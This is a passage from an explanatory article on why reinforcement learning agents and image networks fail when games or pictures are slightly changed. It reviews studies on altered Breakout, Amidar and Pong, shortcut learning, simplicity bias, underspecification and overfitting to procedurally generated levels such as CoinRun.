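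| Random Target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |
| Half Negative Bricks | −3.80 ± 7.55 | 1.55 ± 6.41 | 5.77 ± 4.30 |

Schema Networks received ready-made objects, so comparing them with an agent that sees only pixels would be unfair. The middle column shows results for a second A3C agent, which Kansky and colleagues gave extra image layers marking the shape each pixel belonged to and the parts of the paddle. The extra layers helped with the raised paddle and in Juggling, but made almost no difference with Middle Wall or Random Target. Information about objects was not enough by itself, because the agent still lacked rules that apply at any position and a way to plan with them.

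For the last row, all the agents trained on boards with good and bad bricks in random places, so the test gave them a new arrangement of familiar colours. The Schema Network's lead is smaller here, and the spreads overlap heavily.

The raised-paddle result has several weaknesses as evidence that a master of Breakout fails after a small change. The most serious is that the first row has no A3C score for standard Breakout, because none was reported, so nobody can calculate how far the agent's score fell. Vicarious' own account, *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), describes the A3C agent as having "achieved expert scores on the original game" but gives no figure. Neither publication shows that the agent was superhuman.

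Training was also short. Atari researchers commonly train for 200 million frames, which Machado and colleagues equate to about 38 days of play. A3C had 200,000 frames of standard Breakout, or about 55 minutes at the same frame rate. The comparison is rough because Vicarious used its own, simpler game, and because Kansky and colleagues report that A3C's learning had levelled off within 200,000 frames on the boards with good and bad bricks, though they don't report this for the standard game.

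The A3C averages in the first five rows come from the best two of five training runs, whereas those for Schema Networks cover all five. This choice favours A3C, so it doesn't explain the difference, but it means each A3C average covers only two networks. The spread of ±20.05 around a mean of 0.60 is very wide. Scores could be negative because a dropped ball costs points, so a mean near zero with this spread suggests a mixture of good and bad results rather than an agent that missed the ball every time.

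Kansky and colleagues describe the change as "a few pixels" and give no exact number. (The test with a shift of a single pixel is a different one, from 2025, in a simplified Space Invaders.)

Vicarious published one comparison that includes the missing baseline, also in Space Invaders, where the player shoots at descending aliens from behind bunkers. A3C scored 44.2 out of a possible 50 in the original game. With the bunkers 3% higher, it scored 34.5, a loss of about a fifth, while the Schema Network went from 46.5 to 45.4. An agent that moved at random scored about −9 in both versions, so A3C kept most of its skill after the small displacement. When Vicarious left only one alien, A3C scored 6.94, slightly below the random agent's 7.45, and the Schema Network scored 9.7.

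Schema Networks need a separate vision system to find the objects, and their learning procedure can't handle contradictory data, such as the same situation followed by two different outcomes. Vicarious therefore used games without randomness. It argued that sticky actions were irrelevant to its tests, since an agent that plays unfamiliar variants well can't be replaying memorised moves. *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later tested a related design on Breakout, which was again given the object type of every pixel. After training with one ball, the agent scored about the same with two, without further training. But it sometimes failed to clear the board, because once few bricks were left it could no longer find a future reward to plan for.

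### Retraining on the altered game

In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2019, first released in 2018), Gamrian and Goldberg trained an A3C agent that scored over 400 points on standard Breakout. They then changed only the scenery, in four ways: a brick-sized rectangle in the background, a square that moved between three places, green lines, and diagonal stripes on the left side. The ball, paddle and bricks behaved as before.

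The agent used for the main comparison had trained for 43 million frames and scored 302 on the original game. It scored 3 with the rectangle, 2 with the green lines and 0 with each of the other two changes. The agent had clearly been good at the game, and changes irrelevant to play ruined its performance.

Developers usually deal with a changed task by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the old network on the new task. Gamrian and Goldberg tried several versions for 60 million frames each. Some versions retrained all the layers, while others froze some layers or reset them to random weights. At best, fine-tuning took as long as training a new network. With the added rectangle, it did worse. New networks reliably passed 300 points, while fine-tuned ones struggled to pass 200 in the same time.

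Their own solution kept the agent's weights fixed and changed the images it received. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones, to turn each frame of the altered game into a matching frame of the original. They had no matching pairs of frames to train on, so they also trained the system to return a frame unchanged after translating it into the other game and back. The translations had flaws, with bricks smudged and the ball sometimes missing. Yet the agent now scored 362 with the rectangle, 338 with the diagonals and 300 with each of the other two changes.

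The agent failed because the background had disrupted the way the network extracted the ball and paddle from the screen. Its skill at moving the paddle was still there and worked as soon as the pictures looked familiar. The scores come from one test game per variant and are somewhat flattering, because the researchers chose the version of the translator that scored best in the altered game. The result also isn't zero-shot transfer in the strict sense, because the translator trained on 100,000 frames of the altered game.

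The method worked less well on Road Fighter, a Nintendo driving game whose levels differ in scenery and road width. An agent with over 10,000 points on the first level scored 0 on the next three. Translation raised these scores to 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050. Many cars vanished in translation and others came out in the wrong colour, so the agent crashed into some and avoided others that would have earned it a bonus. The later levels also have bends that the first level doesn't, and the agent can't learn to handle them through image translation.

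Fine-tuning does not always fail. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, had earlier tested A3C on versions of Pong, a table-tennis game, with images that were flipped, shrunk, recoloured or covered in visual noise. They measured the average score during training as a percentage of that achieved by a network trained only on the altered game. Fine-tuning the whole network gave 181% on average, while fine-tuning only the last layer gave 35%. Gamrian and Goldberg describe their results as consistent with this work, but only the last-layer result agrees with theirs.

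The two studies differ in the game and in how the researchers selected runs. Rusu and colleagues averaged the best three of 25 runs, each with different settings, while Gamrian and Goldberg averaged three runs for each method. A third study, *Transferring Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Objective and Augmentation* (2018), again used altered Pong and found that starting from trained weights could do harm, especially with inverted colours. Prior training on a nearly identical game can evidently speed up learning or slow it down, and how big the change looks to a person is a poor predictor of which will happen.

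Rusu and colleagues also examined which parts of a network carried over. In their design, the old network stays frozen and a new one can use its layers. When they flipped Pong horizontally, the new network reused the layers that detect the ball and paddle but had to relearn the layer that turns their positions into actions. When they added visual noise, it relearned some of the early detectors. When the old network had trained on noisy Pong and the new one learned the clean game, all the visual layers carried over.

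### One filled line in Amidar

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) changed the state of the game, whereas a changed background alters only the picture. They rebuilt Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The player walks along a grid of lines, earns points the first time they visit each segment, and dies on touching any of five enemies. In the rebuilt version, a researcher can fill in segments or move characters before play begins.

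They sorted the game's states by whether and how an agent could reach them. On-policy states arise when the trained agent plays from the normal start. Off-policy states never arise when this agent plays, but another player could reach them. Unreachable states obey the rules of the game, but no sequence of actions leads to them from the normal start. An example is a board with the player at the starting point and a distant segment already filled, since the only way to fill it is to walk there.

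Witty and colleagues defend testing agents on unreachable states, even though an agent that only plays the standard game will never need to handle them. Their extreme case is an agent that stores a separate table entry for every state, with no rule connecting the entries. Given enough exploration, it could visit every reachable state and then play perfectly from all of them, yet few people would say it had generalised. No amount of exploration could add an unreachable state to the table, so the agent can't handle one by looking up a stored entry.

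The agent in their tests was an improved form of DQN, trained for about 50 million actions until its score levelled off. In one example, the researchers filled a single line segment before the start, which left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its score fell by a factor of about ten. It also did very badly in games with one to four segments already filled and in games where the player started at a random place. In these games the agent mostly stood still and often died without completing a single segment.

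The network's value estimates were wrong in the same situations. In normal play, they were close to the reward the agent later collected, with small errors in both directions. In the off-policy and unreachable states, they were always too high, and scores tended to be lowest where the overestimates were largest. The agent did better in games it took over from people or other agents than in those with unreachable states.

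An agent may score low in a changed game simply because that game is harder. To check this, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each altered version. Those agents reached 77% of the normal score with filled segments and 90% with random starting places, so a network of this kind can play these versions well if it trains on them. But agents trained with some of the enemies removed reached only 14% of the normal score, even though fewer enemies should make the game easier. The original agent's results in that condition are therefore weak evidence about transfer.

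The researchers then tried remedies that correspond to the classical ones for overfitting:

- Shorter training, which resembles early stopping, gave slightly better scores in the altered games and lower scores in the normal one.
- Smaller networks also helped somewhat. The largest gain came from halving the layers that combine the visual features.
- Random starts, in which each training game began with 30 or 50 random actions, helped most. With 50 random actions, the agent's reward nearly doubled in all the unreachable conditions and in games taken over from people.

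The agent with 50 random actions also beat the original in every condition, so its gains did not come at the expense of normal play. It had not simply trained on the test cases, because random actions by definition can't produce an unreachable state. More varied experience of the ordinary game had improved its policy in states that the game never reaches. The weak effect of the first two remedies suggests that excess capacity was a small part of the problem, and that the larger part was nearly identical openings, which had given the network little training in how a segment's state, or the player's position, should affect the next move.

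### New ball angles and old tunnels

Some changes did little harm. *TOYBOX* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018), from the same group at Amherst, introduced a suite of altered Atari games that included a rebuilt Breakout. The researchers trained two agents with PPO, a more recent relative of A3C, one for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. The agents averaged 407 and 777 points out of a maximum of 864, so both were strong players. The researchers ran 30 trials for each test condition, with one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play.

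In *Toybox*, a follow-up, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) describe a test that launched the ball at angles the agents might never have seen at the start of a game, in steps of 5 degrees around the full circle. The agents did well, though results varied widely between trials. The agent with more training cleared the whole level at least once from nearly every angle. No agent could score from a horizontal launch, because the ball then bounces between the side walls forever. After vertical launches, the agent sometimes made no progress because it kept the ball moving straight up and down through the middle of the board.

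The likely reason for this success is that training had already covered most of the situations that follow a new launch angle, since the ball bounces off walls and bricks in many directions during an ordinary game. In domain adaptation terms, the test changed how often situations occurred more than it introduced new ones. The height of the paddle, by contrast, never varies in standard Breakout. Some newer benchmarks of the time, such as CoinRun, which has procedurally generated levels, put much more variation into training.

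In a second test, Foley and colleagues left a single brick on the board. A player who can aim should remove it quickly wherever it is. The agent typically took between about 20 and 400 steps, depending on the brick's position, with no obvious pattern across the board. After longer training, it could remove more of the bricks quickly, but it was still slow to remove many others.

The last test checked whether the agents had learned to look for tunnels, the strategy for which DQN had become known. The researchers took the full wall and removed all but one brick from a single column, so that one accurate hit would open a way through. They repeated this for every brick on the board. Agents that looked for tunnels should have finished these quickly in any column. Instead, the agent with less training still favoured the right side of the screen, and the other still favoured the centre column, whatever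 the state of the wall.

The test used PPO agents, so it does not prove that DeepMind's DQN dug its tunnels in the same way. But it shows that an agent can score close to the maximum in Breakout, and regularly open a tunnel, without being able to aim for one anywhere else.

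## Why a perfect score can rest on the wrong cue

An agent that opens tunnels in Breakout but cannot aim for one has learned something that works only in the standard game. From about 2018, researchers identified several mechanisms that lead to this result, and a single failure can involve more than one.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the agent controls a paddle on one side of the screen and the game controls the opponent's paddle on the other. A player scores when the ball gets past the other player's paddle. The game keeps moving the opponent's paddle towards the height of the ball, with a small delay. The agent can therefore position its own paddle correctly by following either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

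The frames below are invented for illustration. Heights are in pixels from the bottom of the screen, and the agent's paddle is at 100.

| Frame | Ball | Opponent's paddle | Move when following the ball | Move when following the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game, 1 | 130 | 127 | up | up |
| Standard game, 2 | 85 | 89 | down | down |
| Standard game, 3 | 60 | 63 | down | down |
| Opponent frozen, 1 | 135 | 138 | up | up |
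| Opponent frozen, 2 | 110 | 138 | up | up |
| Opponent frozen, 3 | 70 | 138 | down | up |

In the standard game, the two rules produce the same moves and earn the same reward, so training on more standard games does not favour the rule that follows the ball. If the opponent freezes after hitting the ball, the rules soon produce different moves, and only the one that follows the ball gets the paddle to it.

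Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents learn to follow the opponent in Pong. They let an agent that moved at random play for 100,000 frames, compared the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle in every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 0.996. The correlation may be lower when a strong player replaces the random agent, because a strong player wins points with shots that the opponent can't reach in time.

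Researchers found the problem while testing a type of agent whose decisions a person can read. The agent starts from a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as vertical distance, and then picks an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those relations. In Pong, the tree's questions were about the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely left out the ball.

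To check this, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. In the standard game, the readable agent had won by an average of 17.2 points and a conventional network that learned from the screen image by 16.4, compared with a human score of 14.6. With the opponent hidden, both agents did about as badly as one that moves at random, which loses nearly every point. Several DQN agents had similar drops.

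The game was still playable with the opponent hidden. When the researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the readable agent, it won the standard game by 17.5 points and could also play against the invisible opponent.

For the readable agent, the decision tree is direct evidence of the wrong rule. The evidence about the image networks is weaker, because hiding an object also changes the picture, and a rectangle in the background was enough to make Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent fail. Freezing the opponent is a cleaner test because everything stays visible, and Delfosse and colleagues ran that version too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain that a small program freezes the opponent by overwriting its height in the console's memory with the previous value whenever the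 ball is moving towards the agent.

Researchers had looked inside Pong agents before and missed this. They usually used saliency maps, or importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps for these agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of a sensible player. But a saliency map shows only where the relevant information is, not how the network uses it. It would highlight the opponent's paddle whether the agent aimed shots past the opponent or copied the paddle's vertical position. Blüml and colleagues conclude that with opaque networks, only a change to the game can expose the difference.

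### Shortcuts and the tests that miss them

The opponent's paddle is an example of a shortcut, a cue that gives right answers in training but is not what the task depends on. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues brought many such cases together under this name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). In one, a network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

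Their own demonstration uses simple pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to tell them apart and did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. But because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance (50% with two classes) when stars and moons could appear in any of the four positions.

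At least three rules fit the training pictures: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the network had no way to learn from the training data which of these rules a person had in mind. Testing it on new pictures of the same kind can't distinguish the rules either. That requires a picture in which the cues disagree, such as a large moon in a star's usual corner.

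Unlike an overfitted rule, which fails on a holdout set, a shortcut passes that test and fails only when the distribution changes. Larger datasets don't reliably help, because the same regularities recur in them. For example, most cows in photographs stand on grass, however many photographs a developer collects.

Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that appeared to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, though their eyes are poorly suited to this. The rats were in fact smelling the different paints on the walls. (The story comes from a personal communication, not a published experiment.)

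### Why training favours one cue over another

When several rules fit the data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one a network learns. Wilson and others credit the success of large networks partly to their tendency to learn simple patterns. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues studied the problems this tendency can cause in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020).

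Each composite image had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a photograph of a car or a truck below. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to give the answer. The vehicles were harder to classify than the digits, but a network trained on them alone still reached 95.4% accuracy.

Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on the composites. To find out which half the networks were using, the researchers shuffled one half at a time among the test images. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles changed neither accuracy nor confidence, even when a zero appeared above a truck. The vehicle was also a reliable cue in the 50,000 training images, but the networks had learned nothing usable from it.

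A second experiment shows that relying on the simplest cue can make a network less accurate even on the original task, before conditions change. Shah and colleagues generated data with 50 numbers per example. A single threshold on one of the numbers gave the right answer 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 could give the right answer every time, but its values alternated between the two classes in seven bands, so a network had to find six thresholds to use it.

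Networks of six sizes all scored about 94% to 95% on new examples. Shuffling the imperfect cue reduced accuracy to 49.8%, so the networks had not been using the perfect cues at all. Networks of the same sizes scored 100% when trained without the imperfect cue.

The networks in this experiment had scored 98% to almost 100% in training, more than they could have scored using the imperfect cue alone. They had presumably memorised the cases where the cue was wrong, which means that the same network had both learned a shortcut and overfitted in the ordinary way.

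The researchers tried many training settings in the second experiment and none fixed the problem, though they say this doesn't prove that no settings would. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately disturbed inputs fixed it on their datasets. The main weakness of this evidence is that the data are artificial, and real photographs don't come with cues sorted by difficulty. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had relied on such datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature, and features are easier to define in data that one has built.

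Simplicity in this sense doesn't explain the Pong result, since both rules compare two heights. Delfosse and colleagues suggest instead that the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable signal because the ball flickers on the screen.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Sometimes chance determines which rule a model learns. Training starts from random weights and presents the examples in a random order, and a number called the random seed fixes both. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data.

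Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Its two unknowns are the transmission rate, β, and the average number of days a person stays infectious, D. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and the early case counts determine only this difference. The pair β = 0.3 and D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, as does the pair β = 1.2 and D = 1, so both fit the early data equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak of the epidemic, and the second only about 1.5%.

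To look for the same effect in image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network. These copies shared a first stage of training on 300 million other images and differed only in how the final stage began and ran. They then tested all the copies on heavily distorted ImageNet test pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of ordinary objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and its standard deviation across the copies.

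| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The copies scored almost the same on the standard test. On pixelated pictures, the ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much, and the copies with the best standard scores were not reliably the best on distorted pictures. A developer who trained one network and checked it only on the standard test could not tell how well it would handle distorted pictures.

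The random seed accounts for only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 copies by an average of 56 percentage points, and the standard deviation between copies was only 2.4 points, so practically all of them did badly. The copies differed even less on ObjectNet. Most of the loss must come from something they had in common, such as the training pictures, the network's design or a tendency towards certain cues. BiT lost much less on average, so its size and extra training helped, but its copies still varied.

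Language models provide a clearer case of chance determining how much a system relies on a shortcut. The researchers trained copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All the copies did this about equally well, but they differed in how closely their ratings followed the sex ratio in a profession when they compared a sentence like "a doctor is walking" with one about a man and one about a woman. The correlation between this gender difference in ratings and American employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies.

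D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these cases from what they call structural failures, in which the best possible model for the training data has to use the misleading cue. One example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks contained information from the doctors' examinations that was not in the rest of the picture, so a network trained from another seed could ignore them only by scoring lower on the test. In an underspecified case, a good rule with the same score exists, and the developer needs a way to select it.

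### One-pixel shifts

Other failures come from the way a network processes pictures. Most image networks of the 2010s were convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture and makes the same calculation at every position, so if an object moves, the layer's output should move with it. Designers therefore expected such networks to recognise an object wherever it appeared.

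The problem comes from layers that shrink the picture to save computation. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates it with max-pooling, which divides a signal into pairs and keeps the larger value of each pair. The signal

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal moves one place to the left, with the first value wrapping round to the end, it reads 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and every pair now contains a 1. The output is 1, 1, 1, 1. The pattern of alternating values has vanished, and later layers can't recover it.

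In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss moved each of 1,000 random ImageNet pictures by a single pixel and counted how often the answers of several widely used networks changed. A person can't see the difference between the two versions.

The rate depended heavily on how they presented the pictures. When they shrank each picture and placed it on a black background, one copy of ResNet-50 changed its answer 29% of the time, and another copy, from a different software library, did so 20% of the time. With crops like those used in training, the rates were 14% and 6%, so the often-quoted 30% is close to a worst case. However, the researchers applied the same small shift to every picture rather than searching for one that would fool the network, as in an adversarial attack.

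Azulay and Weiss found that the networks tolerated small shifts only in familiar kinds of pictures, even though their training had included randomly placed crops of every picture. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle at a similar size. In ImageNet, for example, nearly all the pictures of Tibetan terriers are close-ups of the dog's face. The chance that a small shift would change a network's answer was near zero for test pictures that closely resembled training pictures, but close to 30% for those that resembled them least, even with the same kind of crop.

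Zhang's remedy, which is standard in signal processing, is to blur the signal before dropping values from it. His version first takes the larger value in each pair of neighbours, including overlapping pairs, then blurs the result and discards every second value. The original signal now gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the shifted one gives 0.75 throughout, so the outputs still differ but are much closer. In ResNet-50, the strongest blur raised the rate at which answers agreed across shifts by 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the blur, even though blurring could have removed useful detail.

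Azulay and Weiss tested these blurred networks in a later version of their paper. With small pictures on a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time. They explain this with an example in which blurring and sampling a single bright point gives the values 0, 4, 4, 0 in one position and 1, 6, 1, 0 when the point moves one place. Both sets add up to 8, so a layer that only sums them gives the same result. But networks also contain units that pass on only values above some threshold, and a threshold of 5 removes the first signal entirely while letting the 6 in the second through. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) also argues that blurring steadies the output without making it strictly independent of shifts, and proposes a different way of shrinking the signal.

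A network that never shrinks the picture avoids the problem. Azulay and Weiss trained one on the small CIFAR-10 pictures. It was about 80% accurate, as good as an ordinary network of similar design, and shifting a picture never changed its answer. This approach takes a great deal of computation for larger pictures. All these measurements come from convolutional networks designed before 2019, so the percentages don't describe later vision models.

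They also don't transfer directly to game-playing agents, which depend on the positions of objects. The network in DQN shrinks the picture and then passes it to a layer with separate weights for every position. A raised paddle may therefore cause errors for two reasons. The features that represent it may change with its exact position, and they feed into weights that training never adjusted for a paddle at that height.

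### Uncertainty about which environment the agent is in

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that reinforcement learning has a further difficulty, even when the new situations come from the same distribution as the training ones. Seeing only a limited number of levels leaves an agent uncertain about how a new one works, but standard training produces a policy that acts as if there were no uncertainty.

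In one thought experiment, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. The robot can learn every map in the training zoos perfectly, so using the map works 100% of the time there, and the robot learns to rely on it. Suppose it then reads 80% of new maps correctly. It now finds the otters 80% of the time, instead of the 95% it would have achieved by looking through the windows. The robot does worse because it hasn't seen enough maps to read new ones reliably, not because the map is a misleading cue, since every map shows where the otters are.

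The researchers tested a version of this with pictures of clothing in ten categories. An agent guesses a picture's category, loses a point if it is wrong, and has to guess again, up to 20 times for the same picture. A person who wrongly guessed "shirt" would try something else. The DQN agent, after training on 10,000 pictures, repeated its first guess every time, because its first guess had always been right in training.

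Suppose three agents each make a wrong first guess on 10% of new pictures. One keeps repeating its wrong guess and loses 20 points on each of those pictures, or 2 points per picture on average. Another guesses at random after its first mistake and loses about 0.9 points per picture. The third tries the categories from most to least likely, and could lose as little as 0.1 points per picture if its second guess is always right. All three have a perfect score in training. In the experiment, DQN did worse on new pictures than either alternative.

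The general argument treats a new level as a draw from all the environments that are consistent with the agent's experience. Write D for that experience, M for a possible environment and J_M(π) for the expected return of policy π in M. The return to expect in a new level is then

J(π) = Σ P(M | D) · J_M(π)

where P(M | D) is the probability of environment M given the experience. The agent sees the current state but not which M it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability, because part of the situation is hidden from the agent even if the screen shows everything.

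A policy can be best in nearly every possible environment and still do badly by this measure. Suppose the action "switch" earns 1 point per step in environment A, which is 99% likely, and loses 200 points per step in environment B, which is 1% likely. The other action, "stay", always earns 0. Always switching is the best policy in A, but it averages 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01 points per step across both environments. Choosing at random loses only half as much on average, and always staying loses nothing.

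The best policy under such uncertainty generally needs memory, because earlier events in an episode are evidence about which environment the agent is in. An agent without memory usually benefits from some randomness, but only where it is unsure. Adding the same amount everywhere can fail badly.

To put this into practice, the researchers trained four policies on overlapping sets of levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them into one policy that could still choose any action at least one of them favoured. They compared it with PPO on four Procgen games, which have computer-generated levels. After training on 200 levels, the combined policy did better on new levels in three games and about equally well in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO got worse on new levels during training and ended below the untrained policy, while the combined policy avoided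 this decline.

These results are stronger evidence that the method works than that the explanation for it is correct. Penalising disagreement between policies could also reduce ordinary overfitting to particular levels, and combining several policies without the penalty gave part of the benefit. The clothing experiment is better evidence for the explanation, because the agent that guessed at random after a mistake did better than the DQN agent even though both made the same first guesses.

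### Telling the mechanisms apart

A low score on an altered task is compatible with all of these mechanisms, but they predict different results in further tests.

| Mechanism | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary overfitting | The model already does worse on new cases from the training distribution. |
| Two cues that agree in training | When a test separates the cues, the system's actions follow the wrong one. |
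| Simplicity bias | Networks with different seeds and designs all use the same easy cue, and learn the harder one if the easy one is missing from training. |
| Underspecification | Copies with different seeds score the same on the standard test but differ widely on the altered one. |
| Loss of position when the picture shrinks | The output changes irregularly as the whole picture moves pixel by pixel, and returns to its old value at regular intervals. |
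| Uncertainty about the environment | The same network does much better without further training if it tries something else after a failure. |

The regular intervals arise because shifting the image by a whole number of sampling steps preserves the sampled values. For InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks Azulay and Weiss tested, the combined step is 60 pixels in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is sure to be harmless.

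The experiment with the raised Breakout paddle can't separate these mechanisms, because Kansky and colleagues tried only one new height and averaged the scores of two A3C networks. If shrinking the picture were the main cause, scores should rise and fall irregularly as the paddle moves up one pixel at a time. If the problem were weights that training never adjusted for a paddle at that height, scores should mostly decline as the paddle moves further from its usual place. If chance in training decided the outcome, some networks should score well at heights where others fail. The very wide spread of scores is consistent with this last possibility, but two networks are too few to establish it.

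The Amidar agent that mostly stood still after Witty and colleagues filled in one line segment is a similar case. It may have relied on a regularity of the standard opening, or it may have kept repeating a bad action in an unfamiliar situation, like the agent that guessed the same category 20 times. Training with random starts improved its play, but this would help in either case. Forcing a different move whenever the agent got stuck, without retraining it, would help distinguish the two explanations.

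## Training on many varied levels, 2018 to 2026

Random starts improved the Amidar agent by giving it more varied play, but every game still took place in the same maze. In 2018 several groups began to vary the levels. They used procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from a random seed that determines the layout and the objects. They trained agents on some seeds and tested them on others, as in supervised learning. This let them measure an agent's generalisation gap directly and find how many training levels it took to close it.

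### Memorised mazes

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained A3C agents in small grid mazes. The agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids objects with negative ones. The best possible total reward is 2.1 in every maze. The table gives results for convolutional networks on the simplest of three kinds of maze, averaged over the three agents that did best in training.

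| Training mazes | Training reward | Test reward | Training reward, random signs | Test reward, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

Agents reached a perfect training score with all four training sets, but those trained on only ten mazes did about as badly in new mazes as an untrained agent, which scores below zero because it loses a point when time runs out. The gap between training and test scores was almost gone at 1,000 mazes and closed at 10,000. Test scores were lower for the harder kinds of maze.

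The last two columns come from a maze version of the random-label experiment on image networks. In each training maze, the researchers flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half, and kept the same signs whenever that maze reappeared. An object's appearance no longer indicated whether it was worth collecting, so an agent could succeed only by recognising the maze. The agents did this almost perfectly for 1,000 mazes.

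Sticky actions, which Machado and colleagues had recommended as a guard against memorised moves, did not expose this kind of memorisation. When Zhang and colleagues used them in the training mazes, agents trained on 10 mazes still scored about as well as agents trained on 10,000. Starting the agents from random places didn't reveal the difference either. Unlike the Brute, these agents watched the screen and could recover from a delayed step.

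Excess capacity was again a poor explanation for overfitting. Fully connected networks, which have separate weights for every position, scored 0.9 on new mazes after training on 100 mazes and 1.6 after training on 1,000. Larger convolutional networks memorised random mazes at least as well, yet scored 1.4 and 2.0 on new mazes after the same training. Convolution suits this game because an object's value doesn't depend on its position.

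Other games gave similar results. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Torrado and colleagues trained agents on a single level of a game based on Zelda. The agents came close to the maximum score on that level, but on other levels they often scored lower than an agent that moved at random.

### CoinRun and Procgen

OpenAI built a larger test called CoinRun, which Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle or a monster is fatal, and the coin is the only reward. The researchers used PPO to train some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, of which each agent saw about two million. Every agent trained for 256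 million steps, so those with more levels saw more variety in the same amount of practice.

They compared the small convolutional network from DQN with a deeper one from IMPALA, a later DeepMind agent. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

| Training levels | DQN network, training | DQN network, test | IMPALA network, training | IMPALA network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
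| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The deeper network's gap fell from 33 percentage points at 100 levels to 2 at 4,000 and almost zero at 16,000. The smaller network's gap was still nearly 12 points at 4,000 levels.

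Even the agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained on only 100 CoinRun levels solved two thirds of the new ones, although the levels vary widely in difficulty and some are easy. That result is milder than their statement that agents that have mastered ten levels "often fail catastrophically when first encountering the eleventh".

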